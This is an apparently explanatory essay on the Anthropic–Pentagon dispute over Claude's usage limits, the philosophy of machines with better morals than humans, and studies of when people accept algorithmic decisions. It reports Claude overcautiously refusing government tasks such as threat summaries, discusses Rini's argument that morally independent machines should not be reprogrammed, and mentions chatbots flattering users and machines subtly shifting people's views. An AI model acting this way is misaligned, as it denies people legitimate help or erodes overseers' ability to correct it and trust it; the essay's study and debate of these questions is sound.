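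The government opposed the request for a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November the Pentagon could still exclude Claude, but the California ruling still protected Anthropic from the broader measures.

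### What Claude had refused

In this dispute, Anthropic's executives declined a contract term. No AI model refused to take part in a war, and the military had been using Claude in its operations since 2024.

Claude did refuse some smaller requests from the government. The Washington court's record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media. In the best-documented case, Claude would not answer some questions from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for national security work. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

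These refusals look more like excessive caution than a moral stand against the government. A model trained not to help with violence may also refuse to summarise an intercepted threat, even for people trying to prevent an attack.

The Washington court took the refusals more seriously. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The fear makes sense, because a refusal that wastes ten minutes in an office could be disastrous during a rescue. But it also applies to other companies' models. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

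One of the Pentagon's reasons for distrust was that an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, described by RedState, identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The California record does not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. According to Steptoe, the Washington court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In both accounts, someone at Anthropic raised the concern, and Claude did not refuse anything.

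Hegseth's announcement of 27 February required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon for up to six months, even as he accused the company of betrayal. People can evidently keep using a machine after they stop trusting its maker. But replacing software takes time, so the delay doesn't show that officials secretly approved of Anthropic's limits.

### Who chose these values?

Michael complained of a "different policy preference" built into Claude through its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. He was asking who had chosen those values for the military and by what right, whatever their merits.

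The other ways a stance can seem arbitrary explain less of this conflict. Amodei had given detailed reasons for the two limits, and Hegseth had called the concerns understandable. The limits had also been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and officials said they did not want to do what the limits prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement.

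If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little, and the Pentagon objected mainly to a private company setting them. However, officials in a public quarrel have a reason to present their position as a matter of principle. The California court concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, which suggests that wounded pride was part of the motive.

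The government's argument is worth considering, whatever its motives were. Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that makes the laws, but they did not elect Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the country's military should not depend on "unelected tech executives". If the makers of trucks, fuel and radios each added their own moral conditions, an elected government could need their permission to carry out its defence policy.

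The Pentagon also wanted to be sure that its tools would work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming missile would have no time to make that call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, but even an offer to make exceptions would leave the company deciding when to grant them.

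At least one competitor accepted the government's view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff they might think one military action was good and another bad, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report that Techdirt quotes.

Anthropic replied that it was not trying to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that those decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell a service, and the government could still pursue the same policy with someone else's AI.

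This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto. Elected leaders' authority over the army does not automatically extend to what a private company must sell. The Defense Production Act might have given them some authority over that, but Hegseth threatened to use it and never did. The California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found it unlawful to punish Anthropic beyond choosing another one.

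The reply is weaker on reliability of supply. Militaries will find it hard to plan around a supplier that may change its terms, or whose model may refuse a task for reasons they did not anticipate. The government could reasonably prefer a competitor for that reason without thinking Anthropic's values were bad.

Anthropic also had better standing to set its limit on fully autonomous weapons than its other limit. It said that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. A manufacturer is well placed to make such a claim, and the Pentagon could test it. The company would also have to reconsider the limit if the models became reliable enough.

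Anthropic's argument about surveillance was also partly technical, since Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But Anthropic also called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights", as Harris and Cho report. Engineers have no special authority on that question, which courts and legislatures normally settle. Parnell said that the law already prohibited such surveillance, and Anthropic answered that existing laws were not written with AI in mind. When a use is lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it, its legality is weak evidence of what voters would accept.

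### A contract cannot remove a model's values

The Pentagon's demand would not have resolved Michael's complaint. Deleting two prohibitions from the contract would give the military permission to use Claude for more tasks, but it would not change the values Anthropic trained into the model. Claude might still refuse a task the contract allows, as the commercial version did at the CDC. It might also carry out a task the contract forbids, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

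Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company could not access the model once the Pentagon had installed it. The court seems to have recognised that the training mattered separately from any later access.

This reasoning would apply to every AI supplier. All developers decide what their models will and won't do, and a model that carried out any lawful order would also reflect a policy preference, the Pentagon's. Michael could accept this and say that the Pentagon's preference is the right one for a military model because the Pentagon answers to elected leaders. That is a reasonable argument about who should choose a model's values, but to make it he would have to give up the idea that a model could have none.

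The Pentagon could also learn more about a model's values before relying on it. Its staff and outside cloud companies already tested each new version of Claude on realistic tasks. Such tests could reveal a tendency to refuse threat assessments, and the two sides could then agree on a correction. Tests could not cover every situation that might arise in a war, so commanders would still need human planners or a second model ready to take over.

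### Who took Anthropic's side

Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), called the rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. More people began using Claude after the government's actions, according to Harris and Cho, though the publicity alone could explain that.

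These reactions are weak evidence of whether people would accept an AI that refused orders. Someone can admire a company for turning down a contract and still be horrified by a drone that ignores its commander. The officers who supported Anthropic were also volunteers with strong opinions and may not have been typical of people in uniform.

A survey experiment could separate these attitudes. Service members would all read about the same cancelled air strike, but the versions would differ in whether a lieutenant refused the order, the drone refused it, or the supplier's contract prohibited it. The stated reason would be either the law of war or the supplier's own ethics. If participants accepted the drone's refusal when the reason was the law but not when it was the supplier's ethics, they would be objecting to the source of the rule rather than to a machine refusing an order.

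## A machine with better morals than ours

People who reject a machine's moral view usually think the view is wrong, but they may sometimes be the ones who are wrong. Rini considers that possibility in her essay on robots and concludes that people would never let a machine become morally much better than they are, because they would not recognise the improvement.

### Universal truth or human nature

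Whether a machine could have better morals than ours depends partly on what morality is, and Rini contrasts two old answers. One is the "Celestial" view, that morality is the same for anything that can make choices. She counts Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick as Celestials. Kant thought the duty not to lie bound every rational being, and Sidgwick wanted people to judge actions from "the point of view of the universe".

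On the "Organic" view, morality grows out of the nature of the creatures that live by it. She traces this view from Aristotle through Hume and Darwin to Bernard Williams. Organic thinkers can still criticise their own culture. If they notice that it values men above women for no good reason, they have grounds to change their minds, because they want their values to be consistent and justifiable to others.

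A Celestial should want machines to copy human morality only if humans have got it roughly right. Otherwise machines should do better, and that might be easier for them, since evolution has not made them favour their own children. Rini imagines a driverless car in 2026 taking a parent's two children to school when three unfamiliar children appear on a slippery road. The car cannot stop in time, and it can avoid killing them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where its two passengers will almost certainly drown. A car that judged from the point of view of the universe would swerve to save the three.

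Rini's Celestials would call the parent's attachment to the two passengers "logically arbitrary", a complaint people usually make about machines, but the accusation is doubtful. The parent can accept that other parents feel the same way about their own children, so the attachment is not inconsistent, and nearly everyone understands "they are my children" as a reason. Celestials also need not all approve of the swerve. Sidgwick's followers would count the lives, but many Kantians deny that saving more people is enough to justify killing fewer. Even Peter Singer, a utilitarian who sees no objective reason to favour one's own child, accepts that governments should let parents do so. If everyone tried to care equally for all children, some would get overlooked.

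On the Organic view, by contrast, a morality that suited machines' nature would probably differ from ours, because machines will not be born, grow old or have children as humans do. Developers could instead make machines as much like people as possible, but Rini thinks it would be cruel to create such a being. A machine that understood human morality could ask why it had been given human values, and the true answer would be that they were useful to its makers. She thinks discovering this would make the machine suffer. Unlike her argument about switching machines off, this objection depends on machines being able to suffer.

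### Why people would switch it off

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the leading human player. Its 37th move in the second game was so strange that some expert commentators took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game and lost only one of the five. Even its creators could not explain how it chose its strategy. Rini imagines a machine that teaches itself morality in a similar way, and her argument about it has four steps:

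1. A machine with better morals than ours would sometimes disagree with us, or it would be no better.
2. People could not tell its improvements from its errors, because both would look wrong to them.
3. Its disagreement would therefore look like moral decline.
4. If people still had the power to switch it off, they almost certainly would.

The disagreement might be milder than Rini's examples suggest. The philosophers Price and Vold (2018) note in *Living with artificial intelligence*, an essay for the University of Cambridge, that people do rather poorly by the standards they want machines to meet. A machine could therefore improve on people just by keeping to principles they already accept. A hiring program that ignored applicants' surnames would contradict many managers' decisions but not their beliefs about fairness, so they might find it embarrassing but would have little trouble understanding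 it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't tell better morals from worse. Go has clear winners, and Rini infers from AlphaGo's wins that it made good moves. But a win shows only that a player's moves were good enough overall, and some of them may have been poor. Even if morality had wins and losses, a machine with an excellent record could still be wrong about a particular question, such as whether sofas deserve as much care as babies.

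Without a record of how often a machine's moral answers were right, people could test it on questions they were already sure about. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, considers an obvious objection to testing any moral expert, which is that anyone who knows enough to check the expert's answers seems not to need one. He replies that a person can be a good judge of some values, check the expert on those, and then trust the expert on others. For example, people might test a machine on cruelty to children and then consider its advice on how to treat fish.

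This would be useful but not conclusive, because two sets of principles can agree on every familiar case and differ on a new one. For example, Rini's machine that protects both babies and sofas would pass any test that covered only babies.

### Reforms that people resisted at first

Moral disagreement can stop looking like decline over time. Price and Vold mention three freedoms whose loss most people now see as progress: keeping slaves, putting children to work in factories, and smoking in restaurants. Many people resisted these reforms at first and later changed their minds, probably for several reasons.

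British opponents of slavery appealed to feelings their readers already had, since any parent could imagine having a child sold. They also supplied evidence of what slavery was like, such as the life story that Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published in 1789. Many campaigners gave up sugar that slaves had grown, which showed that they would make sacrifices for their principles. Smoking bans had a different advantage, because people could try a smoke-free restaurant and find that they liked it.

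Persuasion was not always enough to end slavery. Britain and the United States both outlawed it before everyone agreed that they should. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million when it abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, and the United States ended it only after a civil war.

A machine could also offer reasons and evidence, perhaps better than those human reformers had. But it doesn't eat sugar, so it cannot give it up. People may be less willing to make a sacrifice when the adviser asking for it cannot make it too.

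These examples also benefit from hindsight, because people call a moral change a reform once they have come to approve of it. In the early twentieth century, many educated people saw forced sterilisation of disabled people as progress, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing it. Its supporters offered reasons and cited experts. Rini is therefore right that improvement and decline can look alike at the time. But the end of slavery shows that people can learn to tell them apart when they have reasons they can follow and years to debate those reasons. Her prediction is more convincing when a machine gives people neither the reasons nor the time.

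It is also less certain than Rini suggests that people would switch the machine off. Rini's evidence is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began praising Hitler within hours. Microsoft shut it down, and Rini asks how anyone would have known if Tay had been on its way to a higher morality. But Tay was repeating what internet trolls had taught it, so nobody had any reason to think it was.

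People may tolerate the moral views of a machine they need, as the Pentagon did when it demanded up to six more months of access to Claude. They can also leave an adviser switched on and ignore it. Rini's prediction fits a machine that acts on its moral views much better than one that only gives advice. In surveys, even people who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers were reluctant to buy one.

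### Reasons that people can follow

Rini proposes that people treat intelligent machines as good parents treat teenagers. People should let machines reach moral conclusions that no human accepts, provided the machines can give intelligible reasons. A reason is intelligible if a person can see that it might move someone morally, even if that person disagrees with it. If a machine meets this condition, people may argue with it and try to persuade it, but they should not reprogram it. They should step in only when its actions risk obvious, immediate harm.

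In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) also compares machines with children. Three- and four-year-olds will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton accepts that it is dangerous to build highly capable machines that can question their goals on such grounds, but he thinks it is more dangerous to build ones that cannot.

The car that drowns its passengers would meet Rini's condition, since anyone can see why three lives might count for more than two. The parents in her example would understand why the car did it and still be horrified. The exception for immediate harm does not help them, because children die whichever way the car steers. The machine that protects sofas would fail Rini's condition unless it could identify something about sofas that a human could care about.

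The condition excludes less than it seems to. Loyalty to one's own people is an intelligible reason, and people have used it to justify massacres. Reasons have also become much easier for machines to produce since 2017, when Rini worried that a machine might be unable to explain itself. ChatGPT can argue fluently for either side of the trolley problem. A fluent reason may have little to do with how a machine reached its answer.

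People can test a machine's reason by checking whether it predicts the machine's other judgements. If the reason for protecting sofas is that someone made them with care, the machine should give a handmade chair the same protection.

Suppose, though, that sofas do matter morally, for reasons no human can grasp. The machine's view would then seem arbitrary without being so. A machine that understood those reasons could not as easily have reached the opposite view, but nobody could tell the view from a fault in the machine's training. People could reasonably refuse to live by it, though they would be wrong to treat their confusion as proof that it was false. If the machine protected sofas consistently, people could at least plan around its behaviour.

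Being right would not give the machine the standing to decide for others. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even when human experts agree that it is correct. According to the paper, when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respecting that person's dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. On this view, the parents in Rini's story could object to the car even if it was right to swerve.

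Railton's comparison with governments and corporations gives some reason to be less strict. These bodies also make decisions that nobody can fully trace or explain, and people have learned to live with them by building institutions to keep them in check. But people run those institutions, and they can take responsibility when something goes wrong.

### Borrowing someone else's moral beliefs

If the machine might be right, it is less clear whether people are reasonable to resist it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about human advisers. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. He feels that something is wrong with relying on it, even if moral truths are objective and some people know many of them. How wrong it seems depends on what the user takes from the adviser, as the racegoer's car can illustrate:

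- Facts: she believes the car when it tells her how many horses die in races. Howell sees no problem with this.
- Conclusions from her own values: the car works out that racing conflicts with what she already believes about animals. He finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if she does not know whose values the car is applying.
- New values: she has never cared about animals, and starts to think they matter only because the car says so. He finds this the most troubling.

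Howell doubts that the unreliability of advisers fully explains unease about moral advice. Suppose a man with amnesia learns that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for him to adopt the belief again for that reason alone, even if he had no reason to think he had been a poor judge. If Howell is right, some unease about a machine's moral advice would remain even if the machine were an excellent judge, and it wouldn't come from distrust of machines.

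Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that the problem is a lack of understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in similar cases. If the racegoer merely believed the car about horse racing, she would have to ask it again about greyhound racing, which she could judge for herself if she understood the case against racing horses.

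Hills also thinks that taking moral beliefs on trust affects the moral worth of an action, which depends on doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing without responding to what makes it right. Howell is more concerned with character, because a person may accept on trust that she ought to help the needy and yet feel no urge to do it. Hills answers that the feeling may come later, and that accepting the belief on trust could be the first step towards it.

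She accepts some deference, since children need it, and so do some adults whose judgement is poor. She takes one example from the philosopher Karen Jones, about Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who point it out, even when he cannot see it himself.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) presents Peter's position as ordinary. Sliwa describes a couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend, partly because they stand to gain from one answer and partly because the friend may be better at judging fairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray.

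Sliwa argues that in the examples that make moral deference look bad, something other than the deference is at fault. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it will ruin his expensive suit. The call is disturbing because he needed to ask, but once he is in doubt, he does well to listen.

Enoch (2014) goes further in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, arguing that people are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert because they have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. He agrees that deference feels fishy, and attributes the feeling partly to the emotions that go with moral judgements. For instance, a hospital patient wants a friend to visit out of concern for her, not because someone told him that visiting was right.

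Some invented figures show how strong the argument about risk can be. Suppose a woman is right about 70 per cent of hard yes-or-no moral questions and her adviser is right about 90 per cent, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

If she always trusted herself, she would be wrong in about four out of five of their disagreements. But this assumes she knows how good the adviser is. Suppose she thinks a machine is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. Its expected accuracy is then 70 per cent, the same as hers, and the chance that it is right when they disagree is

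(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5

The disagreement would give her a reason to think again, but not to prefer the machine's answer. Enoch's duty to defer applies when she has good reason to consider an adviser an expert, and Rini argues that people would struggle to tell whether a machine was one.

Sliwa's reasons for trusting a friend apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot has nothing to gain from the wedding, but it gets only the couple's side and tends to agree with its users. It has also never been part of a family, though its training text may include thousands of family quarrels. Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, emphasises how important first-hand experience is in coming to understand morality.

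*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people treat an AI's answer as one piece of evidence among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. The paper is about fields with recognised experts, but the idea also suits moral questions. The racegoer could become less sure that racing is harmless and look into how trainers treat their horses, without giving up her view solely because of the car's answer. She would then be open to the car's reasons while still resisting its conclusion. People do not reliably separate the two, since a recommendation without reasons swayed participants in the laptop experiment about as much as one with good reasons.

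### Applying the user's values or asking questions

Philosophers have designed artificial moral advisers with some of these worries in mind. The most ambitious proposals would let a machine make people's moral decisions for them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a paper on chatbots as moral assistants, objects that someone would have to choose the machine's moral framework and that people's own moral abilities could deteriorate.

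In 2018 Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser that gathers the facts and works out what the user's own principles imply. They modelled it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is impartial and consistent and knows all the relevant facts. Howell uses the term "moral calculator" for a priest who does something similar for a man torn between telling the truth and honouring his parents. People would have less reason to call this adviser's stance arbitrary, because they chose the principles themselves.

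However, an adviser that applies the user's values will also apply bad ones. A slave owner could use it to run his plantation more consistently, and it would tell him to free his slaves only if his other principles required it. The developer could exclude certain principles, but would then have to decide which ones. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* points out that this brings back the problem of choosing between rival moral systems, which the design was supposed to avoid.

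In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic adviser, which questions people about their views and leaves them to reach their own conclusions. The racegoer's car might ask whether she would watch a sport in which as many dogs died, and what makes horses different. This design suits Hills's account best, because answering such questions exercises the abilities that make up moral understanding. But the car in Rini's story has no time for a discussion before it reaches the three children. An adviser can also lead people towards an answer through its choice of questions, while they believe they found it on their own.

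*Beyond Ethical Alignment* argues that an assistant will improve people morally only if it shows them correct and convincing moral reasoning. If so, even a Socratic adviser needs a standard of good reasoning, which its developer has to choose. Its questions also could not lead anyone to a truth that humans are unable to understand. Both designs limit moral advice to what humans can understand, and so give up any other moral truths a machine might have discovered.

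### A moral zoo

Price and Vold doubt that machines with ordinary human morals would be safe. People ignore the suffering of strangers and sometimes contribute to it, and a very powerful AI that did the same would be dangerous, even to its makers. They therefore want such machines to be morally better than people, but they see two problems. It is hard to tell the machines what to aim for when people disagree about it themselves. And if the machines do become better, people who rely on them as moral guides may lose the freedom to run their own lives and end up in what Price and Vold call "a well-curated moral zoo".

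The problem can arise on a small scale. An AI might allocate a health service's resources more fairly than people can, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be a good thing, as it was when slavery ended. But people ended slavery themselves and could explain to their children why it was wrong. If a machine made everyone behave better, there might be nobody left who could explain why the old behaviour was wrong.

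Rini expects people to notice when a machine's morals depart from their own and to stop it. Price and Vold worry that a machine could restrict people so skilfully that they "don't notice the fences". The early ChatGPT experiment gives this worry some support, since participants were poor at noticing that the advice had swayed them. A machine that changed people's views gradually, with a plausible reason each time, might never give them cause to switch it off, even if its morals were slowly getting worse.

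## Design choices that affect whether people accept moral guidance

Designers of machines that give moral guidance must decide whether a machine should explain its advice, treat similar cases the same way, allow objections, make small concessions, and let the public help write its rules. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but usually on algorithms that screen job applicants or divide up snacks. People cannot simply ignore those algorithms' decisions as they could a chatbot's advice, so the algorithms are more like a car that refuses a trip.

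### Decisions based on the day of the week

For *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys of about 400 to 540 Americans each. Participants read short descriptions of decisions by a company's computer program, such as which songs to suggest, whom to hire or which insurance claims to pay. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

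In some surveys, participants also learned that the program had partly relied on the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race and ethnicity. The average legitimacy rating was 26 in a survey that described only the decision and −14 in one that added these factors. Compared with using online activity, using the day of the week lowered the rating by 31 points and using race lowered it by 40. The day of the week therefore had about three quarters of the effect of race, even though hiring by race is insulting and usually illegal, while the main problem with hiring by the day of the week is that it has nothing to do with the job.

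Another survey also told participants how the decision turned out. Using the day of the week led to a drop of 32 points, while a bad outcome, such as a rejected job application, led to a drop of only 15. This suggests that arbitrariness can bother people more than a bad outcome does. However, participants were judging what happened to someone else. An applicant who had just been rejected would probably care more about the outcome, and one who had just been hired might not mind that the decision used the day of the week.

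The adviser in the British studies lost trust because it treated similar cases differently, changing its answer when James became Julie. A company that hires by the day of the week does the same to equally good applicants. But participants in an experiment reported in *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) also wanted decisions to account for personal circumstances, which was in tension with their wish for a consistent procedure.

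### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

People may dislike an arbitrary decision even when it wrongs no one. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one, even when a hiring manager interviews only candidates who wear purple shoelaces.

They consider what a rejected candidate could mean by calling the decision arbitrary. If she means that she could not have predicted it, employers do not generally owe candidates predictability. If she means that no rule constrained it, her complaint would not apply to an algorithm, which follows rules by definition. She most plausibly means that the decision was unreasonable. But employers have no general duty to hire for the good of society or of the candidate, so a decision can only be unreasonable by the standard of the employer's own aims. The shoelace rule is arbitrary in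 this sense because it is a bad way to find good staff.

She would then be complaining that the employer owed it to her to pursue its own interests more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think employers have such a duty. They accept that an employer may have to keep to the criteria it advertised, because candidates relied on them. They also accept that rejecting someone for her race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary. Race sometimes correlates with traits an employer wants, so using it can be efficient and still be wrong.

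An arbitrary hiring rule can do more harm when many employers use the same algorithm. More than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same provider's system to screen candidates. A candidate rejected because one manager dislikes her shoelaces can apply elsewhere, but a quirk in shared software could exclude her from most jobs in her field. Excluding someone so widely is a serious harm that needs a justification, and there is none if the rule is arbitrary. Different algorithms trained on the same data can cause the same harm.

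Machine-learning systems pick up such quirks easily. Creel and Hellman describe one that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. Patients who came by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia, so the system appeared to work until someone tried it at another hospital.

This reasoning applies fairly well to the racegoer's car. If only one manufacturer installed a rule against racecourses, she would have little to complain about, but if every manufacturer did, they would owe her a justification.

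It fits moral advice less well, because an employer screens candidates for its own benefit, whereas an adviser offers to help the person who asks. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to move her father into a care home, but would have said the opposite if she had listed her two options in the other order. It has failed to give the help it offered, and she may have relied on it. That could wrong her as a broken promise would, even if nobody else used the chatbot.

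Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to algorithms so that they do not all exclude the same people. This might be fairer overall but make individual decisions seem more arbitrary. Many people regard lotteries as fair, but a candidate who learned afterwards that she had lost an interview because of a random number might find this no better than losing it because of the day of the week.

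### Explanations, including empty ones

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested explanations on people who had a small stake in the result. They brought 71 people into a laboratory in groups of two to seven and gave each group items such as crisps and chocolate bars to divide and take home. Participants told a website how much they wanted each item, and its algorithm divided the items among them. They rated how fair the result was, saw an explanation, and rated the result's fairness again.

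The explanation described the algorithm's rule and then showed a table of what everyone had wanted and received. According to participants, the rule alone did not make the result seem fair. The table had more effect, but it made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. One woman had received so much that she wondered whether the other person had given it all to her because she was a woman. The table showed that the other person had wanted only certain items. Other participants discovered they had done much worse or much better than the rest of their group. Eight came to disagree with the algorithm's idea of fairness, including one who would have preferred to narrow the gap between the best-off and worst-off members.

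An honest explanation gives people reasons to disagree as well as to agree, so a designer who explains a decision should expect some people to like it less. Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kizilcec about an algorithm that adjusted the marks students gave each other. Explaining how the algorithm worked increased students' trust. When students were also shown the original marks and the adjustments, those who had not received the grade they expected trusted it less.

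The table also made some participants hold the algorithm less responsible. Twelve blamed disappointing results on the preferences people had entered. Blaming the preferences was partly reasonable, but a company could use the same kind of explanation to shift blame for a badly designed rule onto its users.

Explanations that contain no information can also persuade people to agree. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), researchers asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. The table shows how many agreed.

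| Reason given | To copy 5 pages | To copy 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| Being in a rush | 94% | 42% |

Saying "I have to make copies" gave people no real reason to let someone go first at a photocopier, since everyone there has to make copies. It worked as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large.

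Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with software that recommended food. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed an advantage for the real explanations.

A chatbot that declines a request "because it goes against my guidelines" gives an empty reason, much like the person at the photocopier. That may be enough for someone who wanted a rude limerick, but if the photocopier pattern holds, it won't satisfy a racegoer who has lost her day out. Even an empty reason has to sound like a reason, since the one about sentient laptops worked less well than giving no reason at all.

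### Appeals and human oversight

In some of their surveys, Martin and Waldman added a safeguard to each decision. The table shows how many points each safeguard added to the legitimacy rating, compared with only telling the person that a computer had made the decision.

| Safeguard | Outcome not mentioned | Outcome mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A review board hears appeals | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| An outside firm checks the program for bias every year | −3.0 | +3.0 |
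| A professional oversees the program | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| The company has assessed the program's impact | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Only the right to appeal helped in both surveys. Companies and legislators often favour impact assessments, but these lowered the ratings, which Martin and Waldman did not expect. Perhaps an impact assessment made people think of harms that had not occurred to them, or sounded like paperwork that protects the company.

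The right to appeal mattered most when a decision had a bad outcome. These decisions had an average rating of −4 in a survey that mentioned no safeguards and 18 in a different survey, where participants knew the person could appeal. Mentioning any safeguard may have accounted for some of the 22-point difference. When the outcome was good, the right to appeal had almost no effect.

The right to appeal also did little for arbitrary rules. It raised the rating from −22 to −13 when the program had used the day of the week, and only from −34 to −32 when it had used race. An appeal can correct a mistake in applying a rule, but a board that applies the same bad rule will reach the same result. A quick appeal could therefore help a sober driver a lot if her car wrongly classifies her as drunk. It would help the racegoer much less if she had to appeal to the company that disapproves of racing.

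The evidence on human involvement is mixed. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* finds no evidence that human oversight helped, though the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer and explanations made people feel better informed. But in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, people rated decisions fairest when they combined a machine's prediction with a lot of human involvement, and least fair when they were fully automated. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis with 164 participants, found that decisions by Dutch local government seemed less legitimate when no human oversaw the algorithm.

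One possible explanation is that people value a human who makes the decision with a machine's help more than one who only supervises the machine. However, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, a study of public policy decisions, reports that mistakes reduced legitimacy more when a human made them than when an algorithm made the same ones.

### Two percentiles of control

People accept an algorithm much more readily if they can change its answer, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American school students on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

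In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model if they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
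| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so an adjustment of two hardly matters, and people allowed to adjust its predictions by that much changed them by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much. In a third experiment, people who were allowed to adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

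Dietvorst and colleagues found in a further study that people were also more willing to use another participant's predictions if they could change them, so the reluctance was not specific to machines. A designer who offers some control may therefore be reducing people's general resistance to advice rather than their distrust of algorithms.

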